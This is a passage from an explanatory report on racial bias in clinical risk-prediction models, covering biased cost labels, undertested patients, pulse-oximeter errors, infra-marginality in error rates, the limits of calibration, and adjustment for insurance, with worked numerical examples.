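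The score's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients from across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores, which is good evidence that the problem wasn't peculiar to one hospital. With a new label that combined health and cost, but the same sample, inputs and training process, the excess fell by 84% to 7,758. This is good evidence that the label caused most of the gap.

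### How extra inputs can make a biased label worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding inputs to compensate for a biased label can make a model's scores worse. Suppose that two patients have the same diagnoses, and that a model trained on costs gives each a score of 5 on a scale of need. The developer then adds past spending as an input, and the model gives 6 to the patient who spent more last year and 4 to the one who spent less.

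The new scores predict future costs better, but whether they predict need better depends on why the spending differed. If the second patient spent less only because she couldn't get appointments, both patients' true need is still 5, and the extra input raises the average squared error from 0 to 1. If their true needs are 6 and 4, the error falls from 1 to 0. If they are 5.5 and 4.5, the error is 0.25 with or without the extra input. So the extra input improves predictions of need only if true needs differ by more than half as much as the new scores do.

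The general rule has the same form. Let Y be true need, X the basic inputs, Ŷ₁ the prediction from those inputs alone, and Ŷ₂ the prediction with an extra input, where both models learn from the stand-in label. The theorem that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove can be written as:

E[(Ŷ₂ − Y)²] − E[(Ŷ₁ − Y)²] = E[Var(Ŷ₂ | X)] − 2E[Cov(Ŷ₂, Y | X)]

The first term on the right measures how much the extra input changes the predictions for patients who otherwise look alike. The second measures how closely those changes follow true need. If the changes are unrelated to need, or run opposite to it, the extra input makes the predictions worse. But if the label's errors are only random, more information generally helps.

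The researchers tested this on synthetic records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the real ones to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict costs. One used 150 inputs, including race, other demographic details and past spending, and the other used only the 128 inputs that described current health. They counted the patients each model would enroll who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model enrolled more of these patients at every program size, and it also enrolled more Black patients. The experiment removed spending and demographic details together, so it doesn't show which of them made the larger model perform worse.

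### Other tests of the cost label

The cost label also failed a test that developers can run before they train a full model. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) describe their test, AEquity, in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*. AEquity uses a learning curve from a small sample to estimate how much data an algorithm needs to learn the patterns in each group. If the estimates differ between groups for patients with the same label, the label may mark different kinds of patients in each group.

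The test covered 1,024 patients, with equal numbers of Black and White patients. Among patients at high risk of large total costs, the difference between the groups was 0.47 on a logarithmic scale, so one group needed about 1.4 times as much data as the other. With chronic conditions as the label, the difference was indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.16). A developer could use this result to choose between labels, but the test only compares the groups with each other, not with how ill patients actually are. A label that understated illness equally in both groups could therefore pass. A good label could also fail if a disease takes different forms in the two groups.

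In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the kinds of patients whose illness the commercial score understated. They used the same synthetic records, which cover 48,784 patient-years, converted the score into a predicted number of chronic conditions, and grouped patients with similar medical histories. The average prediction was close, at 1.35 conditions compared with 1.36 observed. But the score predicted 0.78 too few conditions for the sickest third, who had high blood pressure and many earlier diagnoses, and too many for everyone else.

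The score understated Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than White patients'. This was partly because 49% of Black patients' records fell in the sickest third, compared with 33% of White patients'. But the gap within that third was still 0.61, so the score also erred more for Black patients than for White patients with similar histories.

Modenesi and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their label. The racial gap was 0.13 conditions with the health label and about 0.60 with the cost label. The cost-label model's gap by sex was larger still. It overstated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, so women tended to have fewer chronic conditions than men with the same predicted cost. The health-label model had no detectable sex gap.

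Replacing illness with cost can create a larger gap by sex than by race, and an audit of race alone would miss it. But the result depends on the model. In the commercial score, the sex gap was 0.11, far smaller than the racial gap. These figures describe synthetic records from one hospital, so they may not hold for the original patients, let alone for other hospitals.

### Untested patients counted as healthy

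Labels based on diagnoses or test results can also be wrong because developers often count a patient without a positive test as healthy, even if nobody ran the test. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) note in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* that many models for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, treat untested patients this way.

Suppose that two groups of 1,000 patients each include 200 who are ill. A model flags 70% of the ill patients and 10% of the well patients in each group, so it works equally well for both. But doctors have diagnosed 80% of the ill patients in group A and only 50% in group B. Suppose the model is equally likely to flag ill patients whether or not they have been diagnosed.

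| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and diagnosed | 160 | 100 |
| Ill but undiagnosed | 40 | 100 |
| Well | 800 | 800 |
| Flagged: ill and diagnosed | 112 | 70 |
| Flagged: ill but undiagnosed | 28 | 70 |
| Flagged: well | 80 | 80 |
| Measured FNR | 48/160 = 30% | 30/100 = 30% |
| Measured FPR | 108/840 = 12.9% | 150/900 = 16.7% |

The true FPR is 10% in both groups. The measured FPR is higher because the audit counts ill patients without a diagnosis as healthy, so it treats their flags as false positives. Group B has 42 more of these flags than group A. If the hospital raised group B's threshold to close the gap in measured FPR, it would remove flags from patients who need them.

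The measured FNR is correct here only because diagnosis doesn't depend on how obvious the illness is. In practice, doctors may diagnose the clearest cases first, and the model may also be most likely to flag those cases. In the extreme, all 100 diagnosed patients in group B would be among the 140 ill patients whom the model flagged. The measured FNR would then be 0%, even though the model missed 60 of the 200 ill patients. The group with the most undiagnosed illness could therefore appear to get the best predictions.

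Wang and colleagues suspected something similar in the readmission models, where some Black patients counted as "false positives" may have needed hospital care that they didn't get. Unmet need would raise the FPR but leave the FNR unchanged, by the arithmetic in the table. It could therefore explain part of Black patients' higher FPR, but it could not by itself explain their lower FNR.

### When undertesting distorts a model

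The example assumes a fixed model, but training a model on incomplete diagnoses can also make it worse. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens distinguish a difference in overall testing rates from undertesting, where one group gets fewer tests than another at the same level of risk. They use proofs and simulations to determine when undertesting makes a model rank patients less accurately in one group than in another.

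If the groups have the same mix of risk factors, and those factors predict illness in the same way in each group, undertesting doesn't create such a gap. The model has no information that distinguishes the groups, so it scores them in the same way.

In the simulations, when one group had more high-risk patients, undertesting that group widened the gap in AUC as missed diagnoses increased. When doctors undertested the other group instead, the gap was at most 0.01, because that group had fewer ill patients to miss.

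The groups may also differ in which symptoms signal disease. Heart attacks, for example, can produce different symptoms in women and men. If doctors order tests mainly for the symptoms typical of men, they will miss women at high risk, and a model trained on the results will learn to rank those women too low. But if doctors always test the highest-risk patients in each group first, the records preserve the ranking of patients by risk within each group, and the model can still learn it.

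These results are about how well the models rank patients by risk, not whether the predicted risks are calibrated, so a hospital that flags everyone above a fixed predicted risk could still miss more patients in the undertested group.

### How much less often hospitals test Black patients

Large differences in testing rates can shrink once researchers compare similar patients. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens found that Black patients received several common tests at lower rates than White patients in MIMIC-IV, a Boston hospital's database that many developers use to train models. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove undertesting, since the two groups may have had different illnesses.

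*Racial differences in laboratory testing* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) made a closer comparison, using emergency visits at the Boston hospital and the University of Michigan. It matched each Black patient's visit with a visit by a White patient who had the same age, sex, main complaint and urgency score from the triage nurse. The table shows the Boston results, and the Michigan results were similar.

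| Test | White patients | Black patients | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count, before matching | 69.6% | 60.5% | 9.1 |
| Complete blood count, after matching | 63.0% | 61.3% | 1.7 |
| Metabolic panel, after matching | 63.2% | 61.7% | 1.5 |
| Blood culture, after matching | 10.3% | 9.5% | 0.9 |
| Troponin, after matching | 17.2% | 19.3% | −2.1 |

Matching removed about four-fifths of the difference in blood counts. Black patients had more tests than White patients for troponin, a sign of heart damage. A label based on troponin might therefore be more complete for Black patients, so undertesting doesn't always disadvantage the same group.

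The remaining differences are much smaller than the one in the worked example. Black patients had about 92% as many blood cultures as White patients. If doctors diagnosed 80% of ill patients in one group and about 74% (92% of 80%) in the other, the measured FPRs would be 12.9% and 13.7%. A testing difference of this size would explain less than one percentage point of an FPR gap.

The true effect could be larger. The study doesn't show which of the untested patients were ill, so a small average difference could hide a big one among people with serious infections. Triage nurses may also have underrated some Black patients' urgency, although the results were similar when the researchers matched patients without using the triage score. And the study covers only people who reached an emergency department.

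Developers can try to correct for missing tests during training. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) proposes an algorithm that estimates the labels of untested patients instead of counting them all as healthy. It reduced bias on synthetic data without lowering the AUC, with similar results on a sepsis task using clinical data. But any such method relies on assumptions about why doctors tested some patients and not others, and the records alone can't confirm those assumptions.

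### Faulty readings and billing codes

A model's inputs can also misstate illness. A pulse oximeter, a finger clip that uses light to estimate blood oxygen, can read too high in people with darker skin. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) compared oximeter readings with blood tests taken at almost the same time. When the oximeter read 92% to 96%, a range that usually causes little alarm, blood tests of patients at the University of Michigan showed a dangerously low level, below 88%, for 11.7% of readings from Black patients and 3.6% of readings from White patients.

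A model that uses the oximeter reading treats two patients with readings of 94% as having the same blood oxygen level, even if one has much less. A larger training set won't help if the model has no other sign of the difference. An audit will also miss the error if its label is based on oximeter readings, such as a drop below 90%.

Billing codes also lose information about why a patient came in. Some US states reduce payments for emergency visits they consider unnecessary, which they identify by the final diagnosis. A child may arrive with chest pain, which could be serious, and leave with a diagnosis of acid reflux. The reflux code makes the visit look minor, although nobody could have known it was minor when the child arrived.

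In *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Insurer Classification* (2023), Pomerantz, De Souza and colleagues applied Virginia's list of nearly 800 "nonemergent" codes to 8.5 million emergency visits by children on Medicaid in several states. The list is a fixed rule, not a trained model, but a developer could easily use its output as a label. It classified 50.3% of Black children's visits as nonemergent, 49.0% of Hispanic children's and 45.3% of White children's. Under Virginia's payment rule, doctors' average payment per visit would fall from $58.90 to $35.96 for Black children and $38.25 for White children.

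The list agreed poorly with doctors' judgments. It classified 40% of visits as nonemergent when doctors had billed them as relatively simple, but 49% when doctors had billed them as more complex. A sound measure of urgency should classify a larger share of the simpler visits as nonemergent.

This makes the list a bad label, but it doesn't prove that the racial difference is an error. Black children may make more emergency visits for minor illnesses because they have less access to a regular doctor. Black children were also slightly younger, and younger children had more visits classified as nonemergent, but the published rates imply that age accounts for only about 0.2 of the 5 percentage points. To tell whether the difference is an error, researchers would need to know how urgent each visit looked on arrival, for instance from triage notes. Pomerantz and colleagues had only insurance claims,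 and they describe their work as a simulation, not an evaluation of Virginia's policy.

### Learning from patients' reports of knee pain

A study of knee pain shows how a better label can reveal need that a standard measure misses. Black patients with osteoarthritis, the wearing down of a joint, report more pain than White patients whose X-rays look equally bad to radiologists. The extra pain may come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or the radiologists' grading system may leave out some of the damage.

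In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021), Pierson, Cutler and colleagues tested these interpretations by changing the label. They trained a neural network to predict from the X-ray how much pain the patient reported, rather than to reproduce radiologists' grades. Radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial difference in pain, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. Results were similar for patients with lower incomes and less education.

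The network's only input was the X-ray, so the knees probably contain signs of pain that the standard grades leave out. Doctors use those grades to help decide who should get a knee replacement. A network trained on the grades could match radiologists perfectly and still miss the same signs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite the study as evidence that a label closer to the true outcome can improve accuracy and fairness.

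The result leaves more than half of the racial difference unexplained. The network could also, in principle, have used signs of race as a shortcut, since networks can recognize a patient's race from some X-rays. It would then predict more pain for Black patients whatever the state of their knees. Researchers can check for this by testing whether the network's predictions still track pain among patients of the same race.

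### How to check a label

Critics of this view can reply that every label has some bias, so switching labels might only replace one racial gap with another. Costs depend on access to care, diagnoses depend on testing, and reports of pain depend on how patients describe it.

An imperfect label can still be better than the one it replaces, and researchers can test labels against evidence that doesn't have the same errors. They check whether patients from different groups who have the same label value, or the same predicted risk, differ on some other measure of illness. If Black patients have worse blood tests, report worse symptoms and die sooner than white patients with the same predicted costs, then costs understate Black patients' needs relative to white patients' needs.

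| Check | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blood tests and blood pressure | They measure the body directly, not spending | Only patients whom someone tested have results |
| Patients' own reports | Researchers can ask people who have had little care | People may describe the same symptom differently |
| Deaths | Official records include people who rarely see a doctor | Deaths are rare, come late and also depend on treatment |

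No single check is decisive, but the checks have different weaknesses, so agreement between them is hard to dismiss. The case against the cost label is strong partly because several measurements agreed. Black patients had more diagnosed conditions, higher blood pressure and worse diabetes than White patients with the same score. If doctors also underdiagnosed Black patients, the true difference in illness would be larger than the count of conditions suggests. The evidence on deaths is less direct, because Obermeyer and colleagues used earlier studies to project differences in mortality rather than counting deaths among these patients. They estimated a difference of 30% from the gap in diabetes and 7.6% from the gap in blood pressure.

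The best check is to collect the missing information. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend measuring the true outcome in a subset of patients when measuring it in everyone would cost too much. Even a subset too small to train a model can be large enough to test one.

In the undertesting example, the hospital could draw 100 apparent false positives at random from each group and test them for the disease. It would find about 26 ill patients in group A and 47 in group B, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Suppose instead that doctors had diagnosed 80% of the ill patients in both groups, and that the model had flagged more healthy people in group B. The measured FPRs could be the same as before, but the hospital would find only about 20 ill patients among group B's 100. A few hundred tests could therefore show whether the records or the model caused the gap.

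To calculate the true FNR, the hospital would also have to test patients whom the model didn't flag. This takes more work because few of them are ill. Among unflagged patients without a diagnosis, 1.6% in group A and 4.0% in group B have the disease. The hospital would need to test about 770 people in each group to detect that difference reliably, which is practical for a questionnaire or a blood sample, but not for a biopsy or another risky test.

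## The view that the gap reflects real differences in risk

Even if a model is accurate, its label is right, and the hospital uses one threshold for everyone, the model's error rates will usually differ between racial groups, because some groups contain a larger share of high-risk patients than others. Corbett-Davies and Goel, prominent defenders of this view, argue that unequal error rates reflect how risk varies within each group more than the quality of the decisions.

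### How one threshold produces unequal error rates

Suppose a hospital has three groups of 1,000 patients each. A model gives each patient in groups A and B a risk of either 10% or 40%, and these predictions are exactly right. Group C has the same base rate as group A, but its patients' risks are either 5% or 60%. The hospital flags everyone whose risk is 20% or above.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
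|---|---|---|---|
| Patients below the threshold | 800 at 10% | 500 at 10% | 800 at 5% |
| Patients above the threshold | 200 at 40% | 500 at 40% | 200 at 60% |
| Base rate | 16% | 25% | 16% |
| Selection rate | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| FNR | 80/160 = 50% | 50/250 = 20% | 40/160 = 25% |
| FPR | 120/840 = 14% | 300/750 = 40% | 80/840 = 10% |

The hospital treats a patient with a 40% risk the same way in group A as in group B. But the model misses half of the outcomes in group A and a fifth of those in group B, and its false positive rate is almost three times as high in group B. Most patients in group A have a low risk, so a larger share of the group's outcomes occurs in patients whose low risk justified not flagging them.

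Error rates can differ between groups with the same base rate. The model flags 20% of patients in both A and C, but its false negative rate is half as high in C as in A because it separates high-risk from low-risk patients better in C.

Economists and statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. The margin is the threshold, where a small change in a patient's risk changes the decision. Whether a hospital applies the same standard to everyone depends on how it treats patients at the margin, but the FNR and FPR also count patients far above and below it.

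A developer could remove one of the two gaps in the table more easily than the other. Under any accurate model, a group's average risk equals its base rate, so average risk will differ between A and B whatever inputs the model uses. The spread of risk around the average does depend on the inputs, so the gap between A and C might disappear if the hospital recorded something more informative about group A's patients. That kind of gap can therefore reflect a poor choice of inputs as well as a real difference between patients.

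Corbett-Davies and Goel defend the single threshold by weighing costs against benefits. Let b be the benefit of acting on a true case and c the cost of acting on any patient, sick or not. Flagging a patient with risk r brings an average gain of rb − c, which is positive only if r > c/b. If treating a disease early is worth 50 times the cost of the test, doctors should test everyone whose risk is above 2%. A higher threshold for one group would deny the test to people who can expect to gain from it, and a lower one would test people who can expect to lose.

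In a longer 2023 version of their paper, Corbett-Davies, Goel and three coauthors prove that, for almost every set of risk distributions, no rule that maximizes total benefit has equal selection rates or equal false positive rates across groups. In this technical sense of "almost every", exceptions exist, but a tiny change in one group's risks would make the rates unequal.

### Comparison with the readmission audits

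The readmission audits found gaps in the direction this view predicts. For LACE in Maryland, as for the waiting-time model, the group with the highest base rate had the lowest FNR and the highest FPR, the same pattern as for group B compared with group A. The published LACE rates also imply that roughly a quarter of flagged patients in each racial group were readmitted, so flagged patients in both groups had about the same risk.

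This match is only weak evidence, because a model that overstates Black patients' risk will also flag more of them, lowering their FNR and raising their FPR. An auditor could test for this by checking whether Black and White patients with the same score return equally often, especially near the threshold.

Refitting the CMS formula narrowed the gap without changing any patient's real risk, so poor fit caused part of the gap. Real differences in risk could still explain much of the rest.

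### Diabetes screening and COVID-19 tests

In the 2023 version, Corbett-Davies, Goel and their coauthors estimated diabetes risk for about 15,000 US adults from age, body mass index (BMI) and race. About 11% of Asian adults and 9% of White adults had diabetes. At a screening risk threshold of 1.5%, which earlier researchers had proposed, the model flagged 81% of Asian adults and 69% of White adults. The false positive rates were 79% for Asian adults and 67% for White adults.

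Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing equitable algorithms*, used the same national survey, inputs and threshold, and also reported a false negative rate (FNR) of 1.7% for White adults and less than 0.1% for Asian adults. Someone who judged the rule by its FNR would conclude that it neglects White people, although it offers screening at the same estimated risk, regardless of race.

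The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that 93% of Asian adults were above the threshold, 12 percentage points more than in the other analysis. The two teams share an author and used the same survey, so details of the sample and the model affect the estimate.

Infra-marginality can also mislead people who study doctors' decisions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a larger share of tests came back positive for Black people than for White people in every US state with data. This suggested that Black people needed a higher risk of infection to get a test. Pierson (2020), in *Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests*, gives a counterexample. Suppose the infection rate is 5% among people without symptoms, 50% among White people with symptoms, and 75% among Black people with symptoms. If doctors test everyone whose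 risk is above 10%, they test everyone with symptoms and nobody else. The share of positive tests is then 50% for White people and 75% for Black people, even though both groups face the same threshold.

Pierson then examined whether this could explain the real figures in Indiana. The method uses each group's population and numbers of tests and positive results in each county to estimate the spread of risk and the threshold for getting a test. The estimated thresholds were generally higher for Black and Hispanic people than for White people in the same county, so the evidence of undertesting remained after Pierson allowed for differences in risk.

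These estimates depend on an assumed shape for the distribution of risk. The records were also incomplete, and in the median county only about half of tests and cases included the person's ethnicity. The main result was the same under three ways of handling the missing data.

Summary rates can even suggest discrimination against the wrong group. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) describes two imaginary cities with the same summary rates. In both, police search 71% of one group of drivers and 64% of another, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches, respectively. In the first city, police search drivers whose risk of carrying contraband is at least 30% in the first group and 35% in the second. In the other city, the thresholds are 30% and 25%, so police search the second group on weaker evidence than the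 first.

### Four ways in which groups can differ

Groups can differ in risk in several ways, and these affect a model differently. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, work out the effects for the best possible model, which predicts the true share of patients with a given set of inputs who have the outcome. As before, X stands for the inputs, Y for the outcome and A for the group.

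In covariate shift and outcome shift, the inputs help cause the outcome. For example, chronic illness helps cause readmission. In label shift and presentation shift, the disease causes the inputs, such as when fluid around the lungs causes a shadow on an X-ray. The last two columns describe the best model that does not use the patient's group as an input.

| Type of difference | Definition | Medical example | Equal calibration? | Equal FNR and FPR? |
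|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) differs, but P(Y given X) is the same | One group has more chronic illness, but patients with the same records are equally likely to return to hospital | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Outcome shift | P(Y given X) differs, but P(X) is the same | One group has more diabetes than another at the same age and BMI | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Label shift | P(Y) differs, but P(X given Y) is the same | Fluid around the lungs is more common in one group but looks the same on an X-ray | Not guaranteed | Yes |
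| Presentation shift | P(X given Y) differs, but P(Y) is the same | A disease is equally common in both groups, but doctors diagnose one group later, so it looks more severe on scans | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

The late-diagnosis example comes from *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024). If the best model also receives the patient's group, it is equally well calibrated for both groups in all four cases, but equal error rates are no longer guaranteed in any of them.

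Groups A and B above are an example of covariate shift, because the same score means the same risk in both groups. Under label shift, the FNR and FPR are equal across groups, but the same flag means different risks. Suppose that a network flags 70% of X-rays with fluid and 10% of those without, whatever the patient's race, and that 10% of one group and 30% of another have fluid. Out of 1,000 patients in the first group, the network correctly flags 70 and wrongly flags 90, so 44% of flagged patients have fluid. Out of 1,000 in the second group, it correctly flags 210 and wrongly flags 70, so 75% of flagged patients have fluid.

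An auditor should therefore expect a readmission score to have unequal error rates when one group is sicker. But if an X-ray network has no information about the patient's race, a difference in how common the disease is would not by itself create a gap in the false negative rate.

However, many X-ray networks can infer race from the image, and Pfohl and colleagues show that the best model then makes the same predictions as one given the patient's race. This suggests another possible cause of the racial gap in detecting pleural effusion. If effusions were rarer among Black patients in the training data, a network could learn to require stronger signs of fluid before predicting an effusion in a Black patient. Matching the test patients on disease frequency would not change what the network had learned.

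Real groups usually differ in several of these ways at once. For example, Asian and White adults differ in BMI as well as in diabetes risk at a given BMI. Pfohl and colleagues propose using weighted comparisons to investigate which differences are present. Their simulations, with 70,000 synthetic people for each type of difference, generally matched the theory. Their tests on real data used Californian census records to predict income and enrollment in public health insurance, so these tests provide no direct evidence about models that predict illness.

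### Real differences that are not biological

A real difference in risk need not come from biology. Pfohl and colleagues assume in their analysis that some unmeasured factor affects health and is more common in one group, not that race itself causes illness. Poor housing, dangerous work and a lack of nearby clinics could all be such factors. In the diabetes example, Corbett-Davies, Goel and their coauthors say the differences probably come from a mix of environmental and genetic factors, and warn against reading them as effects of race itself.

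Past care can also change present risk. Suppose doctors left a patient's high blood pressure untreated for ten years. The patient is now more likely to have a stroke, so an accurate model will give them a higher risk score. That score reflects an injustice, but lowering it would only make the patient less likely to get help. This differs from label bias, where the patient is ill but the records don't show it.

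A difference in the records may not exist among the patients the model will serve. Some differences do persist, though. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts patients' outcomes from brain scans. Older people are more likely to have Alzheimer's disease wherever doctors use the model, so it should take signs of age into account.

In the second task, a model predicts from photographs of skin whether a biopsy will find disease. The training data include only people who reached a dermatology clinic. If racial groups have unequal access to clinics, the disease may seem more or less common in one group than it is. The model could then diagnose the disease too often or too rarely in that group once access improves.

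Developers need to preserve the age difference but correct the racial one, for example by resampling the training data. The two datasets could have the same statistical pattern, so developers cannot choose the right remedy from the data alone. A higher base rate in a hospital's records is therefore not enough to show that a group really has a higher risk. Researchers also need to know how patients got into the records.

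### Three assumptions behind the argument

The case for a single threshold can fail if the label is untrustworthy, the model fits some groups poorly, or the decision shouldn't depend on risk.

Corbett-Davies and Goel call label bias perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair prediction. The diabetes survey shows how label bias can undermine their argument. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether a doctor had ever diagnosed the person with diabetes. They compared its predictions with a fuller label that also included blood tests, which the survey had given to everyone. The model understated risk in every group, but more so for Black, Asian and Hispanic people than for White people. An auditor who had only the doctors' diagnoses would have found the model well calibrated and might have attributed any gap in error rates to real differences in risk. By the same reasoning,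 an auditor would have judged the commercial score that predicted costs to be fair.

A gap caused by a poorly fitted model can also look like one caused by differences in risk. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their weighted comparisons can't always distinguish the two. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs differs by race, but patients with the same inputs have the same risk. Even a very bad model that ignores race will then have the same error rates across races for patients with the same inputs, so comparing those patients will show no gap.

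A smaller error rate doesn't always mean a better model. Corbett-Davies and Goel show this with risk scores for criminal defendants in Florida. The AUC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for White defendants, but Black defendants had a much higher false positive rate. They made the scores for Black defendants less informative by giving high-risk and low-risk people the same average score. The two false positive rates became equal only when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

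Unequal error rates are stronger evidence of a fault when the task should be equally hard for every group. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues give the example of speech recognition, where leading systems made twice as many errors for Black speakers as for White speakers. There is no reason to expect Black speakers' words to be harder to transcribe, so the likely cause is a shortage of training data. Readmission is different because groups can have different risks, so even the best possible model can have unequal error rates.

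The third assumption is that patients with the same risk should get the same decision. This follows from the formula c/b only if costs and benefits are the same for everyone. Suppose a test is normally worth taking at a risk of 2%, but costs twice as much for someone who loses a day's pay to attend. The right threshold for that person is 4%. A nurse's phone call may do more good for a patient who has no regular doctor, which would justify a lower threshold.

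Risk may also be a poor guide to benefit. Pfohl and colleagues point out that accurate prediction serves patients well if those at higher risk gain more from the intervention and there are enough places for everyone. Neither condition is certain in a program to prevent readmissions. The patients most likely to return may be too ill for a phone call to help, and a hospital has a limited number of nurses. When places are scarce, the hospital has to decide whose needs come first. Benefits to people other than the patient also matter, as when a test for an infectious disease protects others.

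### How calibrated scores can hide discrimination

An auditor who finds unequal error rates hard to interpret might rely on calibration instead. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend checking calibration but warn that a well-calibrated score can still discriminate.

In group A, 800 patients have a 10% risk and 200 have a 40% risk. If the developer discarded the information that separates them and gave all 1,000 patients the group's average risk of 16%, the score would still be perfectly calibrated, because 16% of these patients have the outcome. But nobody would reach the 20% threshold, so the 200 high-risk patients would no longer get help. Doing the same to group B would give everyone a score of 25%, so all of them would be flagged. The hospital would then help every low-risk patient in B and no high-risk patient in A, and a calibration chart would not reveal the problem.

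A bank could deliberately discriminate using scores that are calibrated by race. In an example from Corbett-Davies and Goel, Black and White applicants within each zip code repay loans equally often, but Black applicants tend to live in zip codes with more defaults. If the bank scores applicants by zip code alone and ignores their income and credit history, it can refuse nearly all Black applicants, including many who would repay. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighborhoods.

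Careless data collection can have the same effect. In the 2023 version, Corbett-Davies, Goel and their coauthors added errors to the ages and BMIs of Asian adults in the diabetes data. The less informative inputs pushed the predictions toward the group's average of 11%, far above the 1.5% threshold. The model's scores were still calibrated, but it now flagged 97% of Asian adults instead of 81%, so more of them would have had needless tests.

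The weaker form of calibration requires only that a given score correspond to the same risk in every group. A score equal to one minus the true risk meets this requirement, even though it ranks the patients at lowest risk as those at highest risk.

Calibration on a hospital's data also doesn't show whether a model's predictions are accurate for people missing from the data. In one simulation by Pfohl and colleagues, the data include 80% of people without the outcome in both groups, but 50% of those with the outcome in one group and only 25% in the other. Among people in the data whose true risk is 40%, the outcome therefore appears in 29% of those from the first group (0.20 out of 0.68) and 17% of those from the second (0.10 out of 0.58). A model that receives the group and fits these data perfectly would be calibrated on them. With a threshold of 20%, it would flag the people from the first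 group and miss those from the second, although both have a true risk of 40%.

An auditor can check whether a model leaves out useful information by training a second model on all the data the hospital had about its patients. If the second model identifies many high-risk patients in one group whom the first scored as average, the first left out something important, even if it is well calibrated. This test needs an unbiased label, because extra inputs can make predictions of real need worse when the label is biased. Finding people who never reached the hospital requires data from outside its records, such as a survey that tests every participant.

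## Whether the gap belongs to race or to income, insurance and access

In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are more likely than White patients to have Medicaid. A model that makes more mistakes for Medicaid patients will therefore tend to show a racial gap, even if race makes no difference among patients with the same insurance. Researchers can check for this by adjusting for insurance, income or access to care, which means comparing patients of different races who are alike in those factors. Few audits of prediction models have done this well, usually because they had too few patients or no record of income.

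### How insurance can produce a racial gap

Suppose a model misses 40% of Medicaid patients who have the outcome it predicts and 20% of privately insured patients who have it, whatever their race. Medicaid covers 60% of the patients with the outcome in group A and 20% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNR, Medicaid | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| FNR, private insurance | 20% | 20% | 0 |
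| FNR, all patients | 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 20% = 32% | 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 20% = 24% | 8 points |

An audit by race alone would report a gap of 8 points, although the model treats patients with the same insurance identically. The size of this gap depends on how much the groups differ in insurance and how much insurance affects the FNR:

(0.6 − 0.2) × (40 − 20) = 8 points

Now suppose the model's FNR is also 5 points higher for group A within each insurance type, at 45% and 25%. Group A's overall FNR rises to 37%, and the raw gap to 13 points. To adjust for insurance, an auditor can calculate what group A's FNR would be if it had group B's mix of insurance. This is 0.2 × 45% + 0.8 × 25% = 29%, which is still 5 points above group B's 24%. The adjustment removes only the 8 points of the raw gap that came from insurance.

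When the gap differs between insurance types, the adjusted gap depends on which group's insurance mix is used. If the model misses 50% of group A's Medicaid cases and 20% of its private cases, the gap is 10 points among Medicaid patients and zero among privately insured patients. Adjusting to group B's mix gives a gap of 2 points, while adjusting to group A's mix gives 6. Both calculations are correct, but neither reveals that the whole gap is among Medicaid patients. An audit should therefore report the gap within each insurance type as well as the adjusted average.

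Errors in the records also weaken the adjustment. In the earlier table, race makes no difference within either insurance type. If the records gave the wrong type for a quarter of those patients, the FNR among patients recorded as having Medicaid would be 36% in group A and 29% in group B, because more of group B's "Medicaid" patients would really have private insurance. Adjusting for recorded insurance would leave a gap of about 6 points, although the true gap is zero. Income inferred from zip codes is wrong even more often, so a racial gap that survives adjustment for zip-code income may still be an income gap.

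### Ruling out an explanation without adjusting

If the FNR depended only on insurance, each racial group's FNR would be a weighted average of the rates for the different insurance types, so the racial gap couldn't exceed the gap between the highest and lowest of those rates. In the same way, a factor with a 6-point gap can't fully explain a 10-point racial gap. The table applies this check to audits that measured both the racial gap and the gap for another factor.

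| Model | Racial gap | Gap by the other factor | Could the factor explain the whole racial gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LACE, Maryland | 0.10 (FNR) | 0.06, zip-code income | No |
| CMS formula as published, Florida | 0.18 (FNR) | 0.06, zip-code income | No |
| Emergency waiting times, Hispanic and White patients | 0.22 (equalized odds difference) | 0.13, insured or uninsured | No |
| Pain after surgery | 0.10 (FNR) | 0.36, type of insurance | Yes |

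The same check rules out zip-code income as the whole explanation in all eight comparisons of readmission models. Household income might explain more of the gap. If the true income gap for LACE in Maryland were 0.17, as in the earlier illustration, income could produce a racial gap of 0.10 only if the share of readmitted patients with higher incomes were about 59 percentage points larger among White patients than among Black patients, which is hard to believe.

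Where the table lists "no", the factor could still explain part of the gap, and several factors together could explain all of it. The "yes" for postoperative pain means only that insurance could explain the gap, and only if the racial groups differ in insurance by at least 28 points.

### A weighted comparison

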